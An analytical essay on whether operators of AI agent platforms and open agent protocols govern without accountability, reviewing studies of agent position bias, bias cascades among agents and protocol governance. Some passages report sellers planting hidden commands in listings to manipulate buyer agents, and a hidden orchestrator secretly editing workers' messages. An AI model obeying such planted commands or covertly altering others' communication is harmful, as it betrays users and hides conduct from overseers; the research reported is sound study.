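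As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model pick out the tools that could do the job and then chose among them at random. The smaller model almost never picked an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11 percent of the suitable ones. Random choice makes sense for interchangeable weather services, but for plumbers it would ignore differences in price and punctuality that the tenant cares about.

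An operator's model might also prefer listings that the same model wrote, which would favor sellers who use the operator's writing tools. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference of this kind in data from earlier experiments, which used older models such as GPT-3.5. The order of the texts mattered more, deciding 40 percent of the choices between two texts in the median experiment.

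### What has changed in newer models

Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. Allouah and colleagues offered agents identical products, one of them 1 percent cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o more than 25 percent, while the newer GPT-4.1 failed in about 9 percent of trials with a small discount. Newer models also resist crude manipulation better. When businesses in Magentic Marketplace put fake awards or hidden commands in their descriptions, GPT-4o often paid them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never fooled.

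The best evidence on position in 2026 models comes from a market for data tools. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected ten tools that promise Amazon data and ten that promise Instagram data. They ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions per platform. The buyers were two programming agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only the tools' descriptions, in a new random order for each question. Each tool also had a seller's agent, which could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds, solely to get more customers.

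Tang and colleagues used five models as sellers, and with four of them the tool descriptions remained distinct. Buyers picked the first tool in 8 to 25 percent of cases, against 10 percent by chance, and found the data they needed about as often as before. Sellers running on the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, copied each other's claims until their descriptions were nearly alike. The same buyers then picked the first tool 61 to 79 percent of the time, and their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 88 or 89 percent to about 30 percent, barely better than picking at random.

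Choosing the first of ten tools that often amounts to a position bias of at least 0.51 on the *BiasBusters* measure, slightly above the highest average among the 2025 models. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they give little reason to think that models have stopped favoring the first option. Better models seem to favor it less when the descriptions help them choose. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform, which observes the tools running, publish what each one actually returns. Buyers would then have better evidence than position, but they would depend on the platform's records.

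Popularity figures affect agents' choices even where position has little effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed low position bias, less than humans did. But displaying how often others had recommended each title shifted every model's choices, even when the titles appeared in random order. An operator can therefore influence agents that ignore rank by deciding whether to display such counts.

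None of these tests repeats the one on the timing of offers, so they can't show whether the first-offer advantage has shrunk. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) hints that going first still matters. In its simulated trading markets, the first offer anchored later ones, including those from the other side, although one small GPT model partly reversed the pattern. But this result concerns the prices agents propose, not whose offer they accept.

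### Evidence about operators

The researchers arranged the lists in all of these experiments, usually at random. A commercial operator may rank by relevance, and an agent that trusts the top result may then save its user time. The same trust makes it easy for the operator to divert the user, but neither the experiments nor simulations that build in the effect provide evidence that any operator does so. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives position a weight of 1.30 in an agent's decisions, against about 0.15 for differences in quality and price. Strong steering in such a model follows largely from that assumption. Finding out what operators do requires examining live services, as the French competition authority did when it tested assistants' shopping answers.

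### The agent in the middle

An orchestrator can also influence other agents through what it tells them. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi et al., 2026) studied how far one biased answer spreads among five agents connected in five different ways. In the star, which most resembles an orchestrator with its helpers, a central agent answers first, the other four respond, and the central agent makes the final decision. In the chain, each agent hears only from the one before it. The cycle is a chain that returns to the first agent at the end. In the last two networks, each agent exchanges answers with three of the others in one and all four in the other, and then the agents vote.

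All five agents had the same task, such as predicting from a person's data whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers used 1,000 cases from each of three datasets. They replaced selected answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, along with a sexist explanation. Then they counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, replacing the central agent's first answer in the star network with a biased one changed about 27 percent of the other agents' decisions and about 22 percent of the central agent's own final decisions, which it was free to reconsider. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing, but replacing all four changed about 13.5 percent of the final decisions. In the chain, a biased answer generally did more damage the closer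 it was to the end. The voting networks resisted the bias well until four of the five agents had given biased answers.

Not every change followed the bias. In the chain, Gemma-4-26B-A4B often moved away from the sexist answer, and several models changed some decisions between runs even without interference. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected reasoning from gender but still reversed their decision in the biased direction, so an auditor who read only their stated reasons would miss the bias.

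The experiment used small open models, five identical copies at a time, and an obvious bias. It may understate an orchestrator's influence in one respect, because every agent had the full case and could check the central agent's conclusions. A plumber's agent, by contrast, usually knows only what the tenant's assistant tells it about the leaking tap.

In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested whether it matters that agents don't know they have an orchestrator. Fukui did 365 runs, each with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each group had a known leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader, and some groups' instructions included a long set of ethical principles. In some runs, the agents faced a fictional housing facility that made increasingly coercive demands. In the others, they reviewed a software specification that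 usually contained three planted errors.

Fukui calculated a "dissociation index" for the housing task. It rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. With the ethical principles in place, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a known leader. Private monologue made up 43.7 percent of the orchestrators' actions and 11.2 percent of their workers' actions.

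This is weak evidence of harm. The orchestrator's instructions said that the members were unaware of it and could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to talk to them. Fukui found the gap between orchestrators and workers in a post hoc analysis, and registered the study after collecting the housing-task data but before analyzing them. Nobody systematically checked whether the word counts reflect what the index is supposed to measure.

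The software review can't show harm either, because every group found at least one planted error in every condition. Its scoring also relied on keywords and registered hits in all 60 runs with an error-free document. Fukui reads the perfect scores as a sign that tests of output miss hidden distress, but they fit just as well with the simpler explanation that the hidden orchestrator didn't damage the work.

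Fukui's check on the set-up is more useful for understanding operators' power. The hidden orchestrator edited the group's messages and sent them on as "team policy" updates. Fukui searched the workers' public and private text for signs that they had noticed, such as "censored" or "behind the scenes", and found only false alarms.

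## When an operator governs, and when it is accountable

To govern is to make rules that bind others, enforce them, and adjudicate, which means deciding whether somebody has broken them. An operator does all three when it requires plumbers' agents to reply within an hour, moves slow ones down its list, and decides for itself whether to believe a plumber who says the request never arrived. Power over a booking is not enough to count as governing. If an orchestrator's model misreads a plumber's card, he loses work, but the orchestrator has applied no rule that he could obey or break.

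The idea that a company can govern outsiders in this way became prominent in the study of social media. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) described how platforms such as Facebook regulate what their users post by writing detailed rules and training staff to apply them, much as a legal system would. American law gives platforms a lot of room to do this. The First Amendment protects speech from the government, not from private companies, and a 1996 statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

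Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect AI agents to give platforms finer control, because a company can build its rules into the agent and prevent the forbidden action. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, lists pre-empting as one way of governing, alongside nudging and coercing. If a car can't go faster than 50, its driver never gets a speeding fine to contest in court. An orchestrator that silently discards every quote above a set price constrains a plumber in the same way. Since nobody breaks such a rule, nobody gets a hearing about it. If the definition of governing required formal hearings, it would exclude the most effective rules, so it is enough that the operator has the last word on how its rule applies.

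Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017), a book about employers, uses a wider definition, under which government exists wherever some people can give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of life. She calls a government private when it treats its decisions as none of the business of the people under it. A state can therefore be a private government, as a dictatorship is, and a company that had to answer to its workers would be less of one.

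### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but a critical finding can still ruin a reputation or lead a parliament to act. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

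Suppose the plumber who dropped down the list writes to the operator and receives an automatic reply that mentions "quality signals". He has an explanation of sorts, but he can't question it, and the operator is the only judge of its own conduct. The operator would be accountable if an outside arbitrator could ask for its records and order it to restore his position.

Transparency alone does not make an operator accountable. If the operator publishes its ranking criteria, plumbers learn something useful, but no particular body has to examine whether the operator follows them. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, also differs from accountability. A company can settle a claim without explaining anything, and an ombudsman can obtain a full explanation without awarding compensation. The two often go together because a claim for damages can bring the company before a court.

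Accountability also differs from responsiveness to customers. An operator that drops a fee because merchants are leaving has responded to them, but it didn't have to explain itself to them and could have ignored them if fewer had been leaving. Consulting developers on next year's rules doesn't make an operator accountable either. Bovens classes consultation as participation, because it comes before a decision and involves no judgment of what the operator has already done.

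Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to render him a count of what they possessed. People came to expect accounts from their rulers only much later. On agent platforms, accounts still go mostly upward. Agents' owners publish cards and submit to reviews, while operators explain little about individual routing decisions. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, proposes "Know Your Agent" standards that would add to these upward accounts by recording who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and what it did. Such records would help identify a dishonest plumber's agent, but a plumber with a complaint about the operator would need a comparable record of the operator's decisions.

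### The argument and its stakes

The case against operators has three premises:

1. Operators make and enforce rules for agents that belong to others.
2. The people those rules affect cannot leave at a reasonable cost.
3. No forum can demand reasons from the operators and impose consequences on them.

If all of these conditions hold, operators govern without being accountable. How hard it is to leave matters because a rule binds people only if they can't easily avoid it. A platform's rules are only an offer to a plumber who can move to an equally good platform without loss. The argument also has to be made for a specific group, since the same operator may govern plumbers but not tenants.

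Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains why the conclusion would matter even if operators behaved well. In Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to consider the other's interests. A slave with a kind master may suffer no interference, but the master could still interfere at will, so the slave has reason to keep him in a good mood. Dahl's measure captures the difference an operator makes when it acts, but Pettit's objection applies even if it never does. The possibility of interference has an economic effect in Zhang and Xu's model of platforms that can refuse agents, where developers invest less merely because they could be excluded. A developer might also avoid any feature that competes with the operator's own product, and enforcement records would not show it.

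Lazar argues that governing power can be legitimate if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. An operator that expels the agents of plumbers who take deposits and never turn up serves a justified end, but its procedure may still be illegitimate if it expels people over one unexamined complaint. Even a careful procedure doesn't establish that this company, rather than a court or a licensing body, has the authority to decide who works as a plumber.

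### Consent by contract

Operators can reply that everyone involved agreed to the terms. A department store sets conditions for its suppliers without being considered a government. By this reasoning, if a plumber accepts the terms and lists his agent, an operator that enforces them is only holding him to what he agreed to.

Consent justifies some enforcement. A plumber who promised to reply within an hour can hardly complain if the operator penalizes him for replying the next day. But consent has more to do with whether a rule is legitimate than with whether it counts as a rule. People who join a club or take a job also agree to come under someone's authority.

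The comparison with the store is also weaker where the operator can rewrite the terms. Two firms that negotiate a supply contract must both agree to any change, and a court settles their disputes. An operator writes one set of terms for thousands of participants, revises them when it likes, and usually decides first whether a participant has broken them. The developers whose apps Slack restricted in May 2025 had agreed to terms that allowed for change, but not to that particular change. A court that enforces the contract gives developers little help if the contract lets the operator do as it likes.

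Some people affected by an operator's decisions never agreed to its terms. The operator may reject a plumber's application, and a plumber without an agent may lose customers to those who have one. The operator's defense that participants agreed to a contract is strongest against those who negotiated, such as the large retailers and payment firms that helped Google develop its commerce protocol.

### Whether people can leave

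A more serious objection is that rivals already constrain operators. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research center, argued this in its 2026 comments to the French competition authority. ChatGPT had about 86 percent of the world's chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, but its share fell to roughly 65 percent by January 2026 amid growing competition from Gemini. Meta's assistant still had less than 1 percent even though Meta had put it into WhatsApp. New firms keep raising money, and ICLE adds that even entrants that fail can put competitive pressure on an established company.

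These figures show that a leading position can erode quickly and that a large existing audience doesn't guarantee success. They don't quite support ICLE's claim about how fast leadership changes, because ChatGPT led on both dates. The challenger that ICLE names also belongs to Google, which has a built-in audience. The market is competitive in the sense that one large company can lose ground to another, but this doesn't show that a small entrant could gain ground too.

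The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, draws the opposite conclusion. Its report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) explains why. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers. Each company hopes its agent will become the one interface through which people shop, travel, read the news and deal with public services. Google and Microsoft start with an advantage because of the products around their assistants, of which Colville counts 29 at Google and 18 at Microsoft. A dominant operator could charge merchants excessive commissions, favor advertisers, and use what it knows about people to charge each of them the most they would pay. It could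 also influence what they learn about politics, or use its control over essential services to coerce them.

Colville calls harmful conduct by dominant firms almost certain, which is a stronger forecast than the evidence supports. The count of products shows how many people a company can reach, but not whether it misleads them. Colville accepts that the risks are lower in a competitive market where users can easily change agents, so he and ICLE disagree mainly about how easy switching will be.

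They also have different obstacles in mind. ICLE stresses that network effects are weak, meaning that one person gains little from others using the same model, so a newcomer doesn't need millions of users before it becomes useful. Kapoor and colleagues worry that a new assistant would lack the knowledge of its user that the old one gathered over the years. That obstacle doesn't depend on network effects, so both can be right. If they are, the swings in market share that ICLE cites may partly reflect how new these products are, and users may switch less once their assistants know them well. Researchers could test this by comparing how often new and long-standing users switch, and whether people switch more when they can take their assistant's memory with them.

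Removing obstacles to switching may not be enough to make users switch. ProMarket summarizes research by Louis Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, who found that the EU's ban on self-preferencing had little effect on the popularity of Google Maps relative to its competitors. Users' preference for the service seems to have mattered more than the inconvenience of switching. This partly supports ICLE, since people who stay because they like a product are not trapped. But a business whose customers use Google Maps still needs to appear there, whatever their reasons for using it.

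The same difference between users and suppliers matters throughout the debate, because market shares describe where users go and don't show what a supplier would lose by leaving. Suppose a plumber gets 100 jobs a year, 40 of them through one assistant, and earns a profit of €50 on each. If he leaves the assistant, a quarter of those 40 tenants still find him some other way, so he loses 30 jobs, or €1,500 a year. He will therefore put up with any fee or rule that costs him less than that. If most tenants also consulted another assistant and three quarters of the 40 still found him, he would lose only 10 jobs, or €500.

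A new rival assistant helps the plumber only to the extent that tenants use it. Competition may even hurt him, because assistants could charge plumbers higher fees to fund discounts that attract tenants. Businesses that depend on an assistant can therefore lose a lot by leaving it, even when new assistants can easily enter the market.

Anderson denies that freedom to leave settles the matter. She writes that it would be strange to say that Italians' freedom to emigrate meant Mussolini was no dictator. The comparison shows why a theoretical right to exit is not enough, but closing an account is much easier than leaving a country. How much an operator can impose on the plumber depends roughly on what he would lose by leaving. If he would lose only €10 a year, it would be odd to say that the operator governs him.

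### Whether existing law provides a forum

The claim that no forum exists is false as stated, because ICLE describes an Italian case that contains every element of Bovens's definition. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta for building its own assistant into WhatsApp. It later extended the investigation to new terms that barred companies from WhatsApp's business service if their main product was an AI assistant. Meta explained that the service was meant for businesses to communicate with their customers, and that supporting general-purpose chatbots would take substantial resources. The authority was not persuaded, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms. The European Commission and Brazil's competition authority opened parallel inquiries.

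ICLE takes such cases as evidence that competition law is already flexible enough, because the law has dealt with tying (making people take one product to get another) in operating systems, phones and online classified ads, and adding AI to the product doesn't make the conduct new. The case does show that rival assistants have a forum when a dominant company shuts them out. To prove tying, the Italian authority has to show, among other things, that Meta is dominant in messaging and that its conduct could exclude competitors. But a plumber who drops from third place to thirtieth may not compete with the operator, the operator may not be dominant, and an authority with a limited budget may have no interest in his case.

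Other laws leave similar gaps. Consumer law protects the tenant, who buys the repair, more than the plumber, who sells it. Regulators in the United Kingdom say a company remains responsible for legal compliance however independently its agent acts, and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* quotes their warning that "my agent did it" is no defense. Their position helps with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. The model maker, the orchestrator's developer and the keeper of the registry might each blame the others. Under a clear rule on responsibility, the plumber knows whom to ask, but the rule doesn't oblige the company to answer him.

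European law on large platforms comes closer, at least for some services. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and users. Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, find it surprisingly well suited to stopping the maker of a phone's operating system from shutting out other companies' agents. They treat the possibility that powerful agents will themselves become gatekeepers and steer demand as a separate risk. The law is less certain here, because an assistant that doesn't belong to a designated service may fit none of the Act's categories. According to ICLE's white paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* (2026), the Commission reviewed the Act and decided it needed no amendment for now. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point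 out that the EU's AI Act predates the wide use of agents and faces significant obstacles in governing them.

So the premise should be limited to the claim that, for many decisions about individual suppliers, no outside forum can demand reasons and impose consequences. This narrower claim is plausible, but it is wrong wherever a contract provides for independent arbitration or the law gives suppliers a right of appeal.

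### Whether to add new rules

ICLE opposes new obligations for now, though it concedes that agents may become gateways outside the DMA, even if their makers own no competing services, and that the Act's logic favors covering them. It worries that regulators who act now would have to guess how the technology and the market will develop, and might forbid designs that would have benefited users. But if they wait, new gatekeepers might become entrenched first. ICLE also cites Judge Amit Mehta, who declined to bar Google from favoring Gemini in its Chrome browser because competitors promote their own AI products in the same way.

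Bruegel (2026), a European think tank, gives more weight to the harm from delay. It concludes from past enforcement that it is far better to prevent market power from forming in AI services than to deal with it afterwards. The French competition authority took an intermediate position. According to the trade news site Forkast, the authority's opinion called for full use of the DMA and the AI Act, interoperability between large companies' services and outside agents, and open standards that no dominant operator controls. The opinion may influence lawmakers and companies, but it imposes no obligations on operators.

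The Open Markets Institute report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), by Sally Hubbard, goes further. It recommends that AI agents doing the work of a human representative, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, should owe their clients the same legal duties of loyalty. It also recommends audits, interoperability and protection from surveillance. A duty of loyalty would help the tenant whose assistant books the plumber who pays the highest commission. It would affect plumbers only indirectly. An assistant that serves only the tenant would have no reason to favor a plumber for paying commission, but it would not have to explain to an honest plumber why it passed him over.

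ICLE's objection applies more strongly to proposals that restrict product design than to those that require operators to explain their decisions. Bovens separates accountability from control, which includes orders given in advance. A ban on building an assistant into a browser is control, and if regulators misjudge the market, the public loses whatever benefits the design would have brought. A duty to give an expelled supplier reasons and let an outsider review them prescribes no design, so regulators can impose it without predicting which company will lead the market. The duty still creates work, since somebody has to keep records and answer complaints, and operators may avoid decisions they would find hard to explain.

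### Three cases

Take a company that runs an orchestrator for its own staff. The company's own agents are not third-party agents, so instructing them is ordinary management. It may also admit agents from outside software vendors, and it does make rules for those. But a vendor that dislikes the rules can usually sell to somebody else, which makes the relation closer to purchasing than to governing. (A small vendor with one large customer is less fortunate.)

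The employees have a stronger complaint. Lazar counts the software that monitors Amazon's warehouse workers among the systems that mediate social relations, although it is arguably not a platform. An orchestrator that assigns tasks and logs who completed them can play a similar role. For an employee, leaving means finding another job. Anderson wrote about this relation, and the premises about rules and exit generally hold here, although the rules bind people and not outside agents. Whether a forum exists depends on the country and the workplace. A labor court or works council may be able to demand reasons, while many American employers can dismiss people without giving any.

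A consumer assistant like the tenant's routes requests to outside agents. Its operator clearly makes and enforces rules if it sets conditions for listing, response times and payment. Its individual routing choices are also a form of power, but they count as governing only if they follow a criterion such as a minimum rating. Leaving is hard for a small plumber who gets many of his jobs through the assistant. It is easier for a tenant, who can open another app within a minute, and for a retailer so large that the assistant would look incomplete without it. A competition authority can question the operator about practices that affect the whole market, but the plumber may have no way of making anyone examine why his bookings stopped. The charge that an operator governs without being accountable is therefore strongest when small suppliers depend on a large assistant.

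A non-profit foundation that keeps a protocol makes rules too, since an agent that formats its messages wrongly can't communicate with the others. But the foundation doesn't have to enforce them, because the receiving software rejects the message, and the foundation may never hear about it. If the specification is public, anyone can use it without asking. The premise about making and enforcing rules is therefore only half true here. Leaving can still harm a plumber, because if he adopts another format he loses contact with every agent that doesn't support it, and the more successful the protocol, the more he loses. A board or a group of members may be able to hold the foundation's staff accountable, but that gives a say to the companies that joined, and the plumber probably isn't one of them.

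Chaffer hopes that open protocols will move authority away from platforms by giving agents identities and credentials they can carry between services. But a protocol can't do this alone. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) note that Slack, Reddit and Facebook restrict outside access, and suggest that keeping such data open may take regulation like the rules that make banks share customers' data. If Slack turns a developer away, the developer's dispute is with Slack, however open the protocol. But if the foundation also ran a registry that agents needed in order to be found, and could remove them from it, the foundation would be making rules, enforcing them and deciding who had broken them. Its non-profit status would not by itself oblige it to explain its decisions to anyone.

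## Who controls open agent protocols

A published protocol takes some power away from operators. Anyone can read the rules, write software that follows them and connect without asking permission, and working with several operators at once takes less effort. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) repeats an example from Google's engineers in which fifty assistants and fifty retailers need 2,500 separate connections without a shared standard. With a shared standard, each of the hundred only has to implement it once. But somebody still decides what the next version requires, and a plumber who depends on the protocol has to follow those decisions.

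### Who can change the rules

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists the eight Platinum founding members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 57 more members, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo at Gold level.

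None of these memberships brings a vote on the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the foundation's board handles budgets and recruitment and approves new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. The division is similar at the x402 Foundation, which maintains a payment protocol. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) reports that Premier membership gave PayPal a seat on a board that handles marketing, business oversight and budgets.

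Named individuals make the technical decisions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In early December 2026 the project had two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other Core Maintainers. Under the procedure that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced, anyone can propose a change on GitHub, but the proposal needs a sponsor among the maintainers. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. There are no term limits.

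Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to this structure. Two thirds of the Core Maintainers must agree, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that is the project's legal home. If both leads are in favor, an amendment needs the votes of four of the other six Core Maintainers, whether or not the leads' votes count toward the two thirds. The leads could replace members who disagree, which weakens this check.

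The Model Context Protocol project ties membership to individuals partly to prevent capture by any single organization, but those individuals still have employers. Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026) lists Anthropic as Delimarsky's employer, and Soria Parra already led the protocol when Anthropic owned it. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion that April, along with the appointment of Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services as a Core Maintainer. Her appointment gave Amazon's engineers more influence, but no veto.

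Companies hold the votes at A2A. Google handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. As of March 2026, A2A's steering committee had one seat each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints an employee to its seat and can replace that person. The committee aims for consensus and otherwise decides by majority. Half the members make a quorum, so three votes are enough when only four members attend. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, more than 150 organizations support the protocol, so over 140 of them have no vote.

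The charter describes this as a startup phase and schedules a permanent arrangement for late December 2026, 18 months after the project began, although the committee can pick another date. The committee also chooses the arrangement, and the charter doesn't require it to give small companies a seat.

Google's position is strongest in UCP, which has two governing bodies. The Tech Council decides on technical changes by majority vote. UCP Checker's *UCP Tech Council Expands* (2026) lists 16 seats after five companies joined in April 2026. Google and Shopify have four each, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe, Salesforce, Etsy, Target and Wayfair have one each. Together, Google and Shopify can block any change, and they need one more vote to pass one. The eight single seats come up for election every six months, so their holders may have changed since.

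The other body, the Governing Council, owns the protocol's assets and can veto the Tech Council's decisions and remove the Tech Council's members. Under the April 2026 version of the project's *Governance* file, it has three votes. Google and Shopify cast one each, and for the first year Google also casts the third, as proxy for a vacant seat. The stated reason is to speed up early growth. If the year began with the protocol's launch, Google can outvote Shopify and overrule the Tech Council on its own until January 2027.

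Three outside organizations can apply together to form a working group for their industry. Three makers of plumbing software, for example, could draft rules for booking repairs, but they would need a charter from the Governing Council and the Tech Council's approval for whatever they wrote.

It is much less clear who can change ACP, the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. PPC Land reports that ACP is under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows anyone to copy and modify the text but doesn't establish who decides on the official version.

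### Control outside the specification

Most merchants implement a protocol through software that somebody else maintains, and the maintainer decides which optional functions to include and when to upgrade. *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026), by UCP Checker, a company that makes testing tools for the protocol, counted 5,294 stores with a valid UCP profile on May 12, 2026, of which Shopify ran 5,241. A month earlier, Shopify had moved all its stores to a new version of the protocol in four days. Almost all of the 5,294 stores also offer the same two payment methods, Google Pay and Shopify's card payment, through identifiers that Shopify manages.

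A better-known count is much lower. PPC Land reports that Originality.ai, which makes software for checking text, scanned more than 3 million websites in May 2026 and found UCP on only 26. The two figures differ by a factor of about 200, possibly because the scan mostly missed shops that got the protocol from Shopify without doing anything. UCP Checker found just 53 stores with UCP outside Shopify, which is much closer to 26. Another 597 sites with custom-built shops had tried to support it but had not reached a valid profile. Growth figures also need care, because UCP Checker attributes May's 32 percent rise to improvements in its own crawler. By October, *Your Store Is "Agent-Ready" By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores* (Hunt, 2026) described support as automatic for Shopify's merchants. Shopify therefore made the decision to adopt UCP for most of the stores that use it.

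A conformance mark shows that a product follows the specification. The right to copy a specification doesn't include the right to use its name, and LF Projects sets the trademark rules for MCP, so a developer who changes the protocol may have to call the result something else. Private companies can also issue marks. UCP Checker gives an A to 98.9 percent of its verified stores, which means that their profiles have the right format. But in more than 1,200 test sessions, AI models reached a checkout only 37.9 percent of the time. The company warns against reading this as a success rate for ordinary shopping, since developers use the tests to look for faults. Hunt found a similar gap: agents could put together a checkout but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. If a large assistant required an A, UCP Checker would in effect decide which shops the assistant could use.

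Extensions add functions that the core protocol lacks. UCP allows any company to publish one under its own web domain, and UCP Checker found a store with an extension for scheduling appointments, which would be more useful than a shopping cart to a service business such as a plumber. But an extension works only with assistants that support it. Under A2A's *Extension and Binding Governance*, anyone can propose an extension, but a maintainer must sponsor the experimental version, and the steering committee can archive or remove it.

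Registries matter more to a small supplier. If a registry's operator removes a plumber, assistants that already know his address can still call him, but new customers' assistants won't find him. The governance documents of MCP, A2A and UCP don't set grounds for removing a registry entry or provide a way to appeal, so both depend on the registry's own policy. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) contrasts the Almanac, a public registry with more than 36,000 agents, with the large cloud companies' separate systems for finding agents.

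An operator can also require its own approval on top of an open protocol. According to Gillham's *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption*, a merchant that follows UCP still needs a Google Merchant Center account and has to join a waitlist for Google's approval before it can sell through Gemini or Google's AI Mode.

Credentials raise a similar problem. Since version 1.0, A2A has supported signed agent cards. The signature shows that the holder of a particular digital key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the holder is a competent plumber. For that, an assistant has to trust somebody who vouches for the key, and that party can refuse to vouch or later stop. Dey and Viradecha describe the large clouds' identity systems as proprietary and say it is an open problem whether an agent can prove its identity and reputation on another platform.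 A plumber with hundreds of good reviews on one platform may therefore be unable to prove that record on another.

### Absorbing, re-ranking and replacing services

An orchestrator can have power over the services it calls without controlling the protocol, its registry or its credentials. Hydari and Muzaffar base this argument on "platform envelopment", a concept from research on platform competition in which one platform absorbs another's function by offering it to their shared users. The orchestrator is well placed to do this because users send it their requests and see the results there.

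The orchestrator can re-rank an outside service or use its traffic to build a substitute. It can also drop a whole category of tools or extend the protocol in a way that suits a competitor. An open protocol prevents none of this, because it does not require any orchestrator to call a particular service. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of OpenAI, which introduced plugins in 2023, including one from the software company Wolfram, and later discontinued them on its own authority.

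How exposed a supplier is depends on what it sells. Hydari and Muzaffar expect orchestrators to take over work that is modular and easy to check, such as extracting data from invoices. An audit is harder to absorb because somebody has to sign it, keep the evidence and answer for mistakes. By this reasoning, a company that sells booking software to plumbers is at risk of being absorbed. The plumbers themselves are fairly safe because an orchestrator can't do repairs, but they remain exposed to re-ranking because it can send their jobs to other plumbers.

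A negotiated contract only partly protects a partner. Hydari and Muzaffar recommend asking for notice of technical changes, limits on data use, audit rights and help with the transition if the partnership ends. But an orchestrator can respect an agreed revenue share and still halve the partner's income by sending half as many customers.

The argument shows what orchestrators can do, but gives much less evidence of how often they do it. Openness could also still help indirectly. Hydari and Muzaffar advise suppliers to work with several orchestrators, and a shared protocol makes this easier, though working with several helps only if customers use the other orchestrators too.

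### What a fork leaves behind

Defenders of open protocols can reply that a steering body has little power over users because anyone who dislikes the official version can fork it, which means copying it, changing it and developing it separately. The threat of a fork may restrain the steering body even if nobody creates one, because it could lose users by ignoring them.

Anyone who forks UCP and wants to publish their own function definitions needs new names for the functions. Each function's name starts with a web domain in reverse, as in "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout". Rijo explains that a platform must reject a function's definition unless it comes from the matching domain, in this case ucp.dev. Google holds that domain on behalf of the Governing Council.

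When an assistant contacts a shop, the shop keeps only the functions that both support in the same version. If the assistant recognizes only the official names and the shop lists only the fork's, they have no functions in common. The shop then returns the code "capabilities_incompatible", and the sale does not take place.

A supplier can avoid this by listing both versions. Suppose the plumber gets 40 jobs a year through assistants that use the official protocol, and the assistants behind 4 of those jobs also adopt a fork. If he lists only the fork, he puts 36 jobs at risk, worth €1,800 in profit at €50 each. If he lists both, he keeps all 40 jobs but still works under the official rules for 36 of them, and that number falls only as more assistants adopt the fork.

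Registry entries and credentials are harder to move to a fork. The fork's developers could copy a public registry, but assistants would keep searching the old one until their makers switched them to the copy. A copied credential is useful only if the other side trusts the issuer and the issuer recognizes the fork. The developers would have to persuade either the existing issuers or everyone who relies on them.

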